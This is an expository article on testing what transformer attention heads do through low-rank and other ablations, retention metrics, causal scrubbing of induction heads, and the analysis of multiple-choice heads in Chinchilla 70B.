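# Testing What an Attention Head Does by Low-Rank Ablation and Retained Behaviour

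## Attention heads, low-rank substitutes and how retention is measured

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Even GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

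Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internals compute its outputs, have proposed roles for many such heads. For example, they may claim that one head copies a name from earlier in the sentence and that another flags words that have already occurred. A functional account is a claim about what a head responds to and how it then affects the model's output. To test one, a researcher can replace the head with a substitute, a simplified version that keeps only what the account mentions, and run the model. If the behaviour survives, the account passes. How hard the test is depends on what the researcher removed, what replaced it and how the researcher scored the result.

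Many substitutes keep only a few directions in the space of vectors that the head works with, a method called low-rank ablation.

### Inside one head

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. In GPT-2 Small the vector has 768 entries. Components read from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and write to it by adding their result.

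Heads in the same layer run in parallel. The original description of the transformer stacked their results and multiplied the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding together a separate term for each head. A researcher can therefore replace one head's term without changing the other heads' terms in that layer.

The formulas below follow the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The residual stream at token $i$ is $x_i$, a row of $d$ numbers. A head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each shrink a vector from $d$ entries to $d_{\text{head}}$, and $W_O$ expands a vector from $d_{\text{head}}$ entries back to $d$. In GPT-2 Small, $d$ is 768 and each layer has 12 heads, so $d_{\text{head}}$ is 768 divided by 12, or 64.

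The head first computes a query $x_i W_Q$ for the current token and a key $x_j W_K$ for each token up to and including it. The product of query and key is a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

This is the QK circuit. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

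Researchers call the table of these weights the attention pattern, and they say that the head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. Finally the head takes a weighted sum of what it reads at those tokens and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O.$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends, regardless of why it attends. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. A token's unembedding direction is the vector that raises its logit. A head that copies a name should therefore write along that name's unembedding direction, or at least write something that later layers turn into it.

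The two circuits behave differently under simplification. With the attention pattern held fixed, the head's output is linear in its input, so halving the input halves the output. The attention pattern is not linear in the scores, because it is computed with a softmax. If three tokens have scores 2, 0 and 0, their attention weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. Halving the top score lowers that token's weight to 58%, but adding 3 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. A part of the QK circuit that raises every score by the same amount can therefore have large parameters and no effect on the pattern.

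In GPT-2 Small, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can read or write, is at most 64. For $W_{OV}$, this is because $W_V$ reduces the input to 64 numbers, and $W_O$ cannot recover any distinction lost in that step. $W_{QK}$ has the same limit because the query and key have only 64 entries each. Every head is therefore already low-rank, and a low-rank ablation tests whether it needs all 64 directions for some behaviour or only a few, such as five or one.

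This is more complicated in newer models. Most of them encode position by rotating the queries and keys, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a head has a different QK matrix for each distance between two tokens, each still of rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. Many also share keys and values among a group of heads, which Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, call nearly ubiquitous in open models. Cutting a direction out of a shared value matrix changes every head in the group, so a researcher testing one head has to make the cut on that head's own copy. The formulas also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer.

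### Rank and truncation

Singular value decomposition is the usual tool for ranking a matrix's directions by size. It writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$M = \sum_{r} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $u_r$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_r$. For an OV matrix, each piece takes the component of the head's input along $u_r$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_r$, and writes the result along $v_r$. For a QK matrix, each piece adds to the score the product of $\sigma_r$, the query-side token's component along $u_r$, and the key-side token's component along $v_r$.

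Truncation to rank $k$ keeps only the $k$ pieces with the largest singular values. No other rank-$k$ matrix comes closer to $M$ in squared error summed over the entries. The squared norm of $M$, the sum of its squared entries, equals the sum of the $\sigma_r^2$, so the share a truncation keeps is the sum of the $k$ largest $\sigma_r^2$ divided by the sum of them all.

That share can mislead badly. Take the matrix

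$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 3 and 1. Its squared norm is 9 + 1 = 10, and truncation to rank one keeps 9 of the 10, or 90%. Feed the truncated matrix an input along the second axis, though, and the output is zero, where the original gave 1. On such inputs the 90% approximation has lost everything.

Now suppose that real inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The original matrix then produces outputs with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 100 along the second. The truncated matrix keeps only the variance of 9, about 8% of the total of 109. This share depends on the inputs, so it can't be calculated from the weights alone.

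"Low-rank" has another use in the literature on attention. Serret and colleagues review methods that speed up a model by approximating the table of attention weights between all pairs of tokens. The singular values of this table often decay quickly. The truncations discussed here act on a head's fixed weights, or on the vectors going in and out of it, rather than on this table, which changes with every text.

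### Choosing the directions to keep

All these interventions fit one formula. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $k$ directions that the researcher has chosen to keep, and let $h_{\text{ref}}$ be whatever fills the gap. The substitute's output is

$$\tilde h = hP + h_{\text{ref}}(I - P).$$

The formula leaves the head intact if $P$ keeps everything and fully removes it if $P$ keeps nothing, which is the reference ablation. Researchers can also apply the same method to the head's inputs by filtering the vectors that go into its queries, keys or values. The choice of $P$ determines what the experiment can show, and researchers commonly make it in one of four ways.

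Researchers can build a low-rank substitute from the top singular vectors of the head's weights. This requires no data and no hypothesis about what the head does. But it has the same weakness as the toy matrix, because a large singular value doesn't show whether inputs ever point in that direction or whether any later component uses the output.

They can instead run the model on many inputs, record the head's outputs (or its queries, keys or values) and keep the principal components, the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most. In the toy example this method picks the second axis, which is the right choice for reproducing the output. But if the behaviour under study depends only on the first axis, keeping the second preserves 92% of the variance and none of the behaviour.

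A researcher can use a functional account of a head to choose which directions to keep before measuring anything. If the account is that the head copies the name it attends to, the substitute keeps the head's output along that name's unembedding direction and discards the other components. The substitute is rank one for any single sentence, but the direction differs for each name, so over a long list of names the kept directions may span everything the head can write.

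The remaining way is to use an optimiser to select the directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) gives each singular direction an adjustable mask value and trains these values on an objective with two terms. The first is the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical. The second penalises every direction that the mask keeps. For QK matrices, unlike the rest, the method drops the masked-out part without putting a corrupted input in its place. This is because a score computed from a corrupted input can happen to be close to the original score, and training would then push the mask towards zero for a direction that the task needs.

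A low-rank ablation tests an account of a head only when it uses the directions that the account names. High retention with singular vectors, principal components or a trained mask shows that some small set of directions is enough for the behaviour on the inputs tried. This narrows the search for an explanation, but it would be just as true if the researchers' account were wrong. The trained mask gives the weakest support because training selects directions that retain the behaviour. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 directions out of 64, and if any of them works, a good result on the training inputs is close to guaranteed, so the result needs checking on fresh inputs. Researchers can also interpret the selected directions afterwards, derive a prediction from that interpretation, and test the account by testing the prediction.

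Directions named by an account also need a check, because a substitute may score well merely by keeping much of the head's output. They should be compared with a rank-matched control, a substitute with the same number of directions, chosen at random or by a rule unrelated to the account. Eight random directions from the full 768-dimensional space keep on average 1% of the squared length of a head's output, while eight from the 64-dimensional space in which the head can write keep 12.5%. The second control is much harder to beat and fairer, because it is already accepted that a head writes in its own output space.

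### What fills the gap

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits this method to Michel and colleagues. In 2019, they removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance.

Zero is an arbitrary value, however. A head may add nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on that vector as a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's argument that if a head always adds 100 to the stream, deleting the 100 can wreck the model even though the head's output carries no information about the input. The damage is then weak evidence of what the head computes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster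 Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing components required keeping more of the model to preserve good performance than replacing them with averages did.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper on affine recurrences used mean ablation to judge the first-layer heads of a small model trained on number sequences. With the heads' outputs fixed at their averages over 1,000 samples, the model's squared error went from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concluded that these outputs hardly depend on the input. Although the error doubled, that conclusion is fair if an error of 0.0002 is negligible for the purpose.

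An average still contains whatever the reference inputs have in common, so the reference set must be chosen carefully. The standard illustration is indirect object identification, a task that several of the cases below also use. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and predicts the next word. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once, which is compared with the wrong answer "John", the repeated subject.

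Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task in GPT-2 Small. They found zero ablation noisy, so they used averages instead, taken over sentences with three unrelated names. In the task's own sentences one name always occurs twice, so an average over them would still contain the information that a name had been repeated, which is a large part of what the model needs. They averaged within each sentence template to keep the grammar at every position the same.

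Mean ablation can also be too weak to be useful. *Thinking Sparks!* ran a pilot on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using problems from the AMC mathematics competition. It compared matched sets of five heads and found that mean ablation often barely distinguished between the groups. The main experiments therefore returned to zero ablation. The paper treats a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the heads, in the sense that removing them completely harms it, but not as a faithful estimate of what they contribute when the model runs normally.

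In resampling ablation, the filler is the head's actual output on another input, picked at random. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) did this by shifting the outputs within batches of 25 texts, so that each text received another's. The filler is then a vector the head really produces, which an average may not be. But it also carries content from the other input. A head that copies names will supply a wrong name, where an average would have mixed many names together. The choice among the three fillers can change a retention score a good deal, so a score is hard to interpret unless the filler is reported with it.

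Later heads read the residual stream, so removing an early head can change where they attend as well as what they pass on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two procedures, which differ in whether they let later attention patterns change. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets everything downstream recompute. A pattern-preserving ablation runs the model once normally to save every attention pattern, then again with the head's output set to zero and all heads forced to use the saved patterns. The removal can then alter only what later heads move.

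The choice matters for heads that affect where other heads attend. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it, depend on an earlier "previous-token" head that labels each token with the one before it. This label affects where the induction head attends, so a pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head leaves that effect in place and will tend to make the head look dispensable. The procedure is still in use. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) set one head's attention weights to zero at a time while holding the original attention of all the others.

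The direct effect is narrower still, counting only what a head writes straight into the final prediction. To measure it, *Successor Heads* (2023) let the whole model run, then subtracted the head's output at the end and added the ablated output. The paper studies heads that advance an ordered sequence, such as from Monday to Tuesday, and breaks down by behaviour how one such head lowers the model's prediction error. Successorship scored 33% for the direct effect with resampling, and about the same with mean ablation. With mean ablation it scored 27% for the total effect and only 6.5% for the indirect effect, the part that runs through later components. For this head, the type of effect measured mattered more than the type of ablation, though one head is too little evidence for a general rule. Code that replaces the output at the wrong point in the model can spoil any of these variants without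 raising an error.

### Two scores for the same substitute

Let $M_{\text{full}}$ be the intact model's performance, $M_{\text{ref}}$ its performance under the reference ablation and $M_{\text{sub}}$ its performance with the substitute. Researchers report what survives in two ways:

$$\text{whole-model retention} = \frac{M_{\text{sub}}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{head-effect retention} = \frac{M_{\text{sub}} - M_{\text{ref}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{ref}}}.$$

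Suppose that a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 86% without the head and 89% with the substitute. Whole-model retention is 89/90, or 98.9%. Head-effect retention is 3/4, or 75%, because removing the head loses four percentage points and the substitute restores three of them. Deleting the head outright would still give a whole-model retention of 86/90, or 95.6%, so even a completely wrong account of the head could hardly score much lower. If most heads matter as little as those that Michel and colleagues removed from BERT, whole-model retention for a single head will almost always be high.

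Whole-model retention also takes zero as the bottom of its scale. On a test with four options, a model that guesses gets 25% right, so guessing would "retain" 28% of the performance in this example. The measure is suitable for checking whether one can safely run the simplified model in place of the original. It also becomes more informative when a researcher replaces many heads at once and deleting them all would ruin the model's performance.

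Head-effect retention has its own weaknesses, mostly in the denominator. Suppose deleting the head lowers the score only from 90% to 89.6%, and the substitute scores 89.5%. Head-effect retention is then minus 25%, although the substitute and the deleted head differ by only one question on a test of 1,000. The percentage should therefore be reported with the raw size of the head's effect. The denominator can also be negative. Olsson and colleagues found in small models that removing most heads other than the induction heads raised their measure of in-context learning (how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones). For a head like that, 75% retention would mean that the substitute keeps three quarters of the head's harmful effect.

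An early use of the head-effect scale appears in a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group worked with two-layer models and replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones that followed a stated rule. For a previous-token head, the rule was to attend only to the preceding token, and the substitute recovered 99% of the rise in prediction error (loss) that removing the head caused. For an induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The first account of the induction head was therefore incomplete, and the amended rule still left about a quarter of the effect unexplained. These substitutes have no limit on rank, but the logic of the test is the same as for low-rank substitutes.

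What counts as performance varies from study to study. Wang and colleagues mainly use the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 on their task, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Accuracy, loss and logit difference are all averages, and opposite errors can cancel in them. The substitute in the example might have lost one question in a hundred, or it might have lost eleven and gained ten others. KL divergence, computed input by input, does not allow such cancelling. Since the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, head-effect retention takes the form

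$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sub}}}{D_{\text{ref}}},$$

where the two terms are the average divergences from the intact model with the substitute and with the head removed. It is a stricter standard, and it also penalises changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A head, or a set of directions within it, is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when a researcher removes it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher keeps it and removes the alternatives. Necessity and sufficiency are both matters of degree, and both hold only for the inputs, filler and measure used in the experiment.

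Deleting a whole head tests whether it is necessary, while replacing it with a low-rank substitute tests whether the kept directions are sufficient, usually with the rest of the model running as normal. Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call faithfulness. They knocked out every attention head outside their proposed set and tested whether the remaining model could do the task as well as the full model.

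Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that take over copying names only when the usual heads are removed. This is self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for a missing earlier one. It makes a head look less necessary than it is when the model runs normally, and it raises $M_{\text{ref}}$, which shrinks the denominator of head-effect retention. Redundancy can also occur inside a single head, and a researcher can check for it by reversing the substitute, discarding the $k$ directions that the account names and keeping the other $64-k$. If the named directions retain 75% of the head's effect and the leftover ones retain 10%, the account has identified the directions that carry most of the effect. If the leftover directions also retain 75%, the named ones are sufficient but not necessary, and the account describes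 one of at least two routes through the head.

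## Induction heads tested by resampling what the account calls irrelevant

According to the functional account, when token A has already occurred followed by token B, and A comes up again, an induction head attends to B and raises B's logit. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", and the model splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", the head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs", and the model predicts "ley".

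By then the previous-token head, in an earlier layer, has copied information about "urs" into the residual stream at "ley". The induction head forms a query from the current "urs", which matches the key at "ley", and its OV circuit copies "ley" to the output. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where word pairs memorised in training don't help. They also suggested that such heads in larger models match tokens that are similar but not identical.

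### Knockouts, and keeping one head

Their causal evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, on models at many stages of training. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. For small models that also have MLP layers, which process each position separately, they called the evidence only suggestive. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models.

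Later work narrowed the claim for larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after ten worked examples in the prompt. They removed induction heads but spared function-vector heads, the 2% of heads that contribute most to a compact internal encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. They also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the loss on early and late tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as model size increased. How much removing induction heads matters therefore depends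 on which behaviour researchers measure.

These knockouts don't show what an induction head does. Each one removes everything in the head at once, so its result is the same whichever account of the head is right. For example, a head that raised the score of every word already used in the text would also help late tokens more than early ones, and removing it would reduce in-context learning too.

A knockout can also fail to show that a head matters at all. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models on a matching task. Each sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a new image from one of the two classes, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could only find the answer in the sequence itself. The trained model was right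 99.99% of the time, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads.

Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads barely changed accuracy, though removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered it by about 1%. Singh and colleagues then switched off every second-layer head but one. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, roughly what the other seven achieved without it. Head 3 is thus nearly sufficient for the task but hardly necessary. A researcher who relied on removing one head at a time could have dismissed the other seven, which can do the task together. They also trained models with only one second-layer head active from the start. Every head learned the task to near-perfect accuracy, but more slowly, so the redundancy seems to speed up learning without being needed for the final performance.

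This redundancy affects any test of a simplified Head 3. With the other seven heads running, the reference ablation scores only about one percentage point below the intact model, so head-effect retention has to measure differences within that point. With the other seven switched off, removing Head 3 should leave the model guessing between the two labels in the sequence. It would then be right half the time, so a good substitute could score almost 50 points higher than a useless one. However, the keep-one-head test runs the network in a way that never occurs in normal use. It also keeps the whole head, so it shows that Head 3 can do the task but not which part of its computation is responsible.

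### Swapping in activations from other texts

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Lawrence Chan and colleagues, 2022) tests what an account claims about a model. The researcher first writes the account as a diagram of which parts of the model compute which features. The diagram implies that many activations are interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before.

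Suppose a network takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that one unit checks whether the first number exceeds 3, another checks whether the second does, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) agree on the first check, so if the hypothesis is right, swapping the first unit's activation on one into a run on the other should not change the output. The third number has no role in the hypothesis, so activations that depend only on it can come from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input, making a random permitted swap at every step. A single run can therefore combine many inputs, and it combined as many as 51 in a test on a small model that checks whether brackets balance.

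The method uses resampling because it tests the claim that a component carries no information relevant to the behaviour, which is weaker than the claim that the model could do without the component. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the difference with a model that normally relies on modules 1 and 2 but switches to module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Zeroing module 2 triggers this switch and makes the module look irrelevant. Replacing its output with one from another text does not trigger the switch, so performance drops, correctly showing that the module is relevant.

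A low-rank ablation can be a special case of causal scrubbing. To test whether a few directions hold the feature of interest, the appendix splits an activation into its projection onto those directions and the remainder, then resamples only the remainder. Applied to a head's output, this is the low-rank substitute with the filler taken from the head's output on another text. The induction experiments below instead divide the head's input by the layer-one heads and token positions it comes from, but they use the same logic and score.

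The score, the recovered share of the loss, has the form of head-effect retention, with the loss $L$ as the measure of performance:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ref}} - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_{\text{ref}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

The zero point, $L_{\text{ref}}$, differs between experiments. The general definition in the appendix and the bracket test both use the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The induction experiments use the loss after resampling the induction heads' outputs, which is much more demanding. In those experiments the intact loss is 0.160 and the zero point is 0.213, so a score of 35% means a loss of about 0.194. If shuffling put the zero point at, say, 1.160, the same loss would score 97%. The bracket model's 72% for its most detailed hypothesis is therefore not comparable with the induction scores.

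### From 35% to 89%

The companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, studies an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. It identifies two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first from their attention patterns. It measures loss on web-text passages that end in a token after which induction tends to predict better than word-pair statistics do. The passages are not limited to those where induction gives the right answer, so the test also covers how the heads behave when copying would be a mistake. Scoring every token instead would have lowered the percentages.

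They set the zero point by resampling the two induction heads together, so neither could compensate for the other. This raised the loss by 0.053, the increase that an account of the heads has to explain.

The first hypothesis was the standard account, divided into claims about the heads' three inputs. Under this hypothesis, queries come only from the embedding of the current token, the vector that encodes it before any layer has run. Values come only from the embedding of the attended token. Keys come only from what the previous-token head reads at the immediately preceding position. The test of each claim fed the induction heads activations from another text along every route that the claim left out. The three claims were tested separately, then together.

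| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Match on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat three of them as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
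| 5. Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, and so alter its representation in a predictable way. An induction head can learn to read the altered representation. The first refinement of the hypothesis allows this, but takes the first-layer attention patterns from another text, so that the induction head receives only the typical effect of those heads. This refinement nearly completed the account of the values, which concern what the head copies. Most of the remaining error was in where the head attends.

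The second refinement lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. An induction head may attend more strongly when a longer run matches, as when both " D" and "urs" have occurred before "ley". Three was the smallest number of positions that captured nearly all of this effect. In Adam Scherlis's earlier test, letting his rule match on preceding tokens also raised its score.

The third refinement addressed a flaw in the test. Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All the copies have the same embedding, so the output is the same as if the head had attended only to the current token, but the attention pattern differs from text to text. Swapping in a pattern from another text therefore spoils the output needlessly. The refinement left those three heads and the previous-token head unchanged when computing queries and keys, and the score rose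 to 91%.

They were not satisfied with this, because the hypothesis had improved partly by becoming less specific. A hypothesis that permits no swaps recovers 100% without explaining anything. The fourth refinement restores a specific claim, that for the queries the three heads matter only as if they always attended to the current token. The difference between that and their real output can therefore come from another text. The score is five points lower, but it supports a more definite account.

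The last refinement accounts for the previous-token head not always attending to the previous token. In the word "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". It also departs from its usual pattern after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The authors sorted positions into typical and atypical and swapped attention patterns only within each class. They acknowledge that this is partly wrong because the atypical positions do not all behave alike. The change still brought the total to 89%.

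Testing the claims separately made the first hypothesis look much better than it was, since its weakest part scored 51% but all three parts together scored only 35%. In every row of the table, the combined score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores. For the first hypothesis, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%. The method doesn't guarantee this pattern, but if it holds, an account that is 90% right about each of three inputs recovers only 73% overall.

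The 35% comes from two heads in one very small model. These heads do attend to B and copy it, so the result does not refute the basic account. It shows that one embedding, one previous-token head and one matching token do not supply all the information that matters. Some of the researchers behind the induction-heads paper, asked to guess the result from a description of the experiment, were roughly right, so they already knew that the simple account left a lot out.

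### How a false hypothesis can pass

A low score shows that the swaps removed something useful. A high score is harder to interpret, because the method cannot distinguish between detectors of two features that always occur together in the data. The method also requires suitable inputs to swap. A hypothesis about a particular first name at three particular positions may match only one text in the whole dataset, which leaves no other text to swap in.

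Resampling can even improve performance. Some components suppress a heuristic, which only hurts performance on inputs where the heuristic works. Redwood Research gives the example of heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of the right name in indirect object identification. If an account omits such heads, resampling scrambles their output and improves performance, which can hide the loss from another omission. Resampling can also improve performance by reducing noise. If two error terms each have variance 1 and always move together, their sum has variance 4. Sampling them from different texts makes them independent, which lowers the variance of the sum to 2.

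The appendix also gives a case where a completely false hypothesis scores well. A model has to guess a digit, 0 or 1, that it cannot compute. In easy mode a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, while in hard mode a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy mode and answer "I don't know" in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

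One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. The algorithm replaces each hard question with a random one that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half the time the replacement is another hard question, and the model answers "I don't know". Otherwise it is an easy question on which the model's guess matches the correct answer to the original question, so the guess earns 10 points. Hard questions now average 5 points and easy ones 0.25, which raises the overall average from 0.25 to about 2.6. The score rises because the algorithm uses the correct answers to choose the replacements.

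A reader of the appendix objected that loss is the wrong thing to compare. If a model computes sin(x) and the test data are all zeros, an account under which it computes cos(x) has the same average squared error. The reader proposed comparing the outputs before and after the swaps instead. The reply was that, although the measure should fit the question, matching outputs would not show that an account is correct either. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an account that mentions only the first term would reproduce every output but miss the two components that cancel. Comparing outputs also requires the researcher to explain noise in the model's predictions that may be unrelated to the behaviour.

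The appendix suggests an adversarial check for all these failures. An opponent can add detail to the hypothesis, and then only swaps that both versions permit are allowed. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. In the guessing game, the opponent adds that the mode matters, so hard questions are swapped only with hard ones, and the average returns to 0.25. The authors had no general procedure for cases where the opponent divides the model's computation in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis.

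Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote a few months after publication that he had been wrong to think he understood the percentages: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he could not tell whether one that scored much lower was nearly good enough or useless. In a later review he still called the metric the most reasonable one available, and said that its negative results had led the group to give up interpretability research. Another commenter replied that a hand-written version of the test had largely confirmed an account of how small models do modular arithmetic. Shlegeris proposed using the score while searching for an explanation and then judging the explanation by a practical test, such as whether it helps researchers construct inputs on which the model fails.

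## Multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla 70B and the compression of their queries, keys and values

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind introduced in 2022. It has 80 layers of 64 heads, 5,120 in all, compared with sixteen in the model Redwood Research used to test induction heads. Lieberum and colleagues cut the queries and keys of certain heads from 128 dimensions to three, found that the behaviour survived, and then tried to work out what the three dimensions represent.

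The behaviour is answering a multiple-choice question with a letter. The prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), then ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be the letter of the right option. The model has to work out which option is right and produce its label. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how it produces the label. They took their questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting, and kept to six topics on which Chinchilla does well.

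Of the three Chinchilla models tested, only the largest could answer multiple-choice questions by letter. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 70B model scored 68% and the 7B model 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The 7B model reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into a label. Smaller models have since become able to answer by letter. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post on the Llama 3 family, includes a 3-billion-parameter model that gets at least 90% right when asked which option is a given word.

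### Finding the correct letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues began their search by measuring each component's direct effect on the answer letters. They multiplied the output of every head and MLP layer by the unembedding directions of A, B, C and D, then subtracted the average over the four letters. A component that raises all four logits equally therefore scores zero, even if it helps the model answer with a letter rather than some other token. When the effects were averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

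To check this set, they ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a second prompt that had a different right answer. If the components carry the choice of letter, the model should give the second prompt's answer. The swap recovered most of the intact model's loss and accuracy on that answer.

Swapping single components gave more confusing results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On prompts where the correct answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this, but they suspected self-repair.

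They then sorted the heads by attention pattern, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that token, so that attention to a token with a short value vector counted for little. Some heads attended about equally to all four labels, some mostly to one fixed letter, and some to the last few tokens of the prompt. The heads they called "correct letter heads" attended from the final token to the label of the correct option. One of these, head 62 in layer 40, had the largest direct effect in the model.

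Each option's label comes before its text, and a transformer cannot pass information back to earlier tokens, so the vector at "B" cannot reflect whether the text after "B" is right. In most cases a multiple-choice head must get this information through its query, which it computes at the final token. Lieberum and colleagues traced the query to a few earlier heads, which they named content gatherers. The most important, head 18 in layer 24, attends from the final token to the last token of the right option's text.

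In their account, a correct letter head's query specifies which item in the list is right, its keys specify which item each label introduces, and its OV circuit raises the logit of the letter it attends to. They allowed for exceptions. The label "D" comes after the other three options, so its vector could reflect whether any of them was right, and they thought one head might use this kind of information.

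### From 128 dimensions to three

For each correct letter head, Lieberum and colleagues ran 1,024 MMLU prompts and recorded the keys and values at the four labels and the query at the final token. They split every query and key into its average over the dataset and a deviation from that average, which divides the attention score into four terms:

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q} \cdot \bar{k} + \Delta q \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot \Delta k + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k.$$

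Here a bar marks an average and $\Delta$ a deviation from it. The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they cannot make the head attend to one label more than another. The third could favour the right label, even with an average query, if the keys themselves marked it. In every correct letter head, only the last term carried significant information about which label was right. This agrees with the account, in which the information about the right answer has to come from the query.

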